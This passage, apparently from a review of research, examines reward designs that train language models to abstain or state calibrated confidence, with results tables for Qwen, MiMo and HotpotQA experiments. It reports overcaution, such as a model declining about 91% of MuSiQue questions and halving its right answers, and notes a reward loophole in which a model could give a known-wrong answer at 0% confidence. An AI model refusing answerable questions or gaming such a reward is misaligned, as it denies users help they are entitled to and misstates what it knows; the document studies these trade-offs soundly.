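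Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried two other rewards for abstaining. Each is equivalent to a different penalty for wrong answers, because the threshold depends only on where the reward for abstaining falls between the rewards for wrong and right answers. A reward of −0.5 puts the threshold at 25%, and +0.5 puts it at 75%, the same as k = 3. The last two columns of the table give the score per 100 questions under two penalties.

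| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

They conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best and that +0.5 makes the model abstain too often. But their measure of truthfulness subtracts one point per error, so it favours the training reward that penalises errors by the same amount. If each error subtracts three points instead, the model trained with +0.5 scores higher. Developers should therefore base the reward on how much harm an error would do in their product rather than copy the published value.

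The score on CRAG fell from 37.2 to 32.7 when information was added about which questions the model could answer before training. Wei, Yang and colleagues suspect that this information had become outdated.

### Refusals in short and long answers

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, set a much lower confidence threshold for answering. For short questions, a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0, so answering has a higher expected reward than refusing whenever the model has more than a 10% chance of being right. A quarter of the mathematics problems were unanswerable.

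For long answers, they use an all-or-nothing fact-check reward that requires reference documents to support every claim. They subtract up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for giving little information. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with claim counts calculated from the published averages.

| Qwen3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, right and wrong | 33.7% and 65.9% | 45.4% and 28.9% |
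| SimpleQA, right and wrong | 2.7% and 70.6% | 1.8% and 13.0% |
| Unanswerable factual questions refused | 53.9% | 96.5% |
| Unanswerable mathematics problems refused | 5.5% | 74.2% |
| Biographies, supported and unsupported claims per answer | 4.8 and 11.8 | 6.1 and 1.9 |
| LongFact, supported and unsupported claims per answer | 20.3 and 2.3 | 14.3 and 0.4 |

Even a small reward for refusing removed most of the wrong answers on SimpleQA, where the model almost never knew the answer. In long answers, caution helped more where the model had been wrong more often. In biographies, where most of the model's claims had been wrong, training removed about ten unsupported claims per answer and added a supported one. On LongFact, where about 90% of its claims were already correct, training removed six supported claims along with two unsupported ones.

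The other model in the study, MiMo-7B, learned to abstain before it learned to answer better. On TriviaQA, its wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely changed until later. Stopping training early may therefore produce a model that abstains more often but answers few more questions correctly.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts, then left it out of every test prompt. The model recognised none of the unanswerable questions. It had learned to abstain only when instructed to. Song and colleagues included such an instruction in every prompt, so their high refusal rates may depend on it too. Wang and colleagues advise developers to put the instruction in the system prompt, which the assistant receives with every conversation. Kalai and colleagues likewise suggest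 putting a confidence target there.

### Rewards for stated confidence

A model that only answers or abstains has one threshold built in, but if it states how likely its answer is to be right, each user can apply their own. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to do this with

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and q is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade forecasts. Take an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

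| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.20 |

The model earns most by stating 60%, the true figure. In general, if p is the chance of being right, the average reward works out to

p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only if the stated confidence equals p, so the model always does best to state its confidence honestly. The remaining term, p², rises with p, so the model does best to also give the answer most likely to be right.

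Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, fails even when combined with the reward for correctness, because its penalties have no upper limit. An answer with an honest confidence of 60% would average 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07, less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

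Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested it on six sets of questions outside the training data. The calibration errors are in points.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Six other tests, accuracy | Calibration error |
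|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 53 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 53.9% | 46 |
| Same, with a separate model to estimate confidence | 63.0% | 7 | 53.9% | 24 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 3 | 56.2% | 21 |

The model trained only on correctness was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 37 points, so it must have reported nearly 100% confidence throughout. It gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one only 50% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 69% for the model trained with an added confidence term. Adding that term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point.

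Most of the improvement came from the reward, not from the extra reasoning about uncertainty that the model wrote before stating its confidence. Without that reasoning, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 3 to 9 points, and its answers were less than half as long. Prompting the model rewarded only for correctness to write such reasoning lowered its error only from 37 to 34 points.

This method, unlike Leng and colleagues' calibrated reward models, checks each answer against a known correct one, so it works only on questions whose correct answers are available.

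### New subjects and mixed certainty

The accuracy of a model's stated confidence carries over only partly to new subjects. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 3 points on the kind of question it trained on and 21 on the others. When it gave several different answers to one question, its stated confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, although at most one could be right.

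Abstention has the same weakness. Without retrieved documents, TruthRL's Qwen model reduced its wrong answers on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts, from 76.7% to 5.3%. Its overall score rose, but it declined about 91% of the questions, and its right answers fell by more than half, from 7.9% to 3.6%.

Long answers raise a different problem because a model may know only some of the facts, such as a painter's nationality but not the birthday. If it refuses to write the biography, the reader doesn't learn the nationality, and if it gives a single confidence figure for the whole text, the reader can't tell which part to doubt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, train a model to abstain when its chance of being right falls below a threshold set by the user, and also consider flagging individual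 claims. Wang and colleagues suggest wording each claim as firmly or tentatively as the model's certainty warrants, but say this would need a reliable way to score confidence.

Directly rewarding models for more detail has worked poorly. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for stating as many claims as the original model did, its answers grew longer but less accurate. They also tried rewarding answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's, but the number of claims hardly changed. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) proposes basing the reward for long answers on rubrics instead.

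*KuaFu* (2026), a narrower project, avoided most of the loss by scoring completeness against a known text. It trained a model to answer open-ended questions about long records of a user's behaviour, which the model received in compressed form. The reward covered completeness and four kinds of error, including fabrication and omission. Fabrication fell from 33.5% to 4.5% while completeness stayed near 91.5%. The reward model could compare each answer with the full record, so it could detect omissions. To score a biography written from memory in the same way, a developer would first need a list of what it should contain.

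### Will people accept more abstention?

None of these experiments tested whether ordinary users would prefer the more cautious model. Indirect evidence suggests they might not, since refusing to answer lowered raters' scores more than any other fault in Hosking and colleagues' study. But those raters were judging answers to someone else's questions and had nothing to lose from an error, so a person who has acted on an invented drug dose may judge refusals differently.

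Companies have not settled on one policy either, as the contrast between Claude Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models on AA-Omniscience shows. A separate confidence score would let one model serve both cautious and less cautious products, with an adjustable cutoff like GopherCite's. A medical service could show only answers with at least 90% confidence, while a quiz app could show every answer. But the cutoff's reliability depends on how well the model is calibrated. If the model is overconfident by 20 points on medical questions, 30% of the answers it marks as 90% certain will be wrong.
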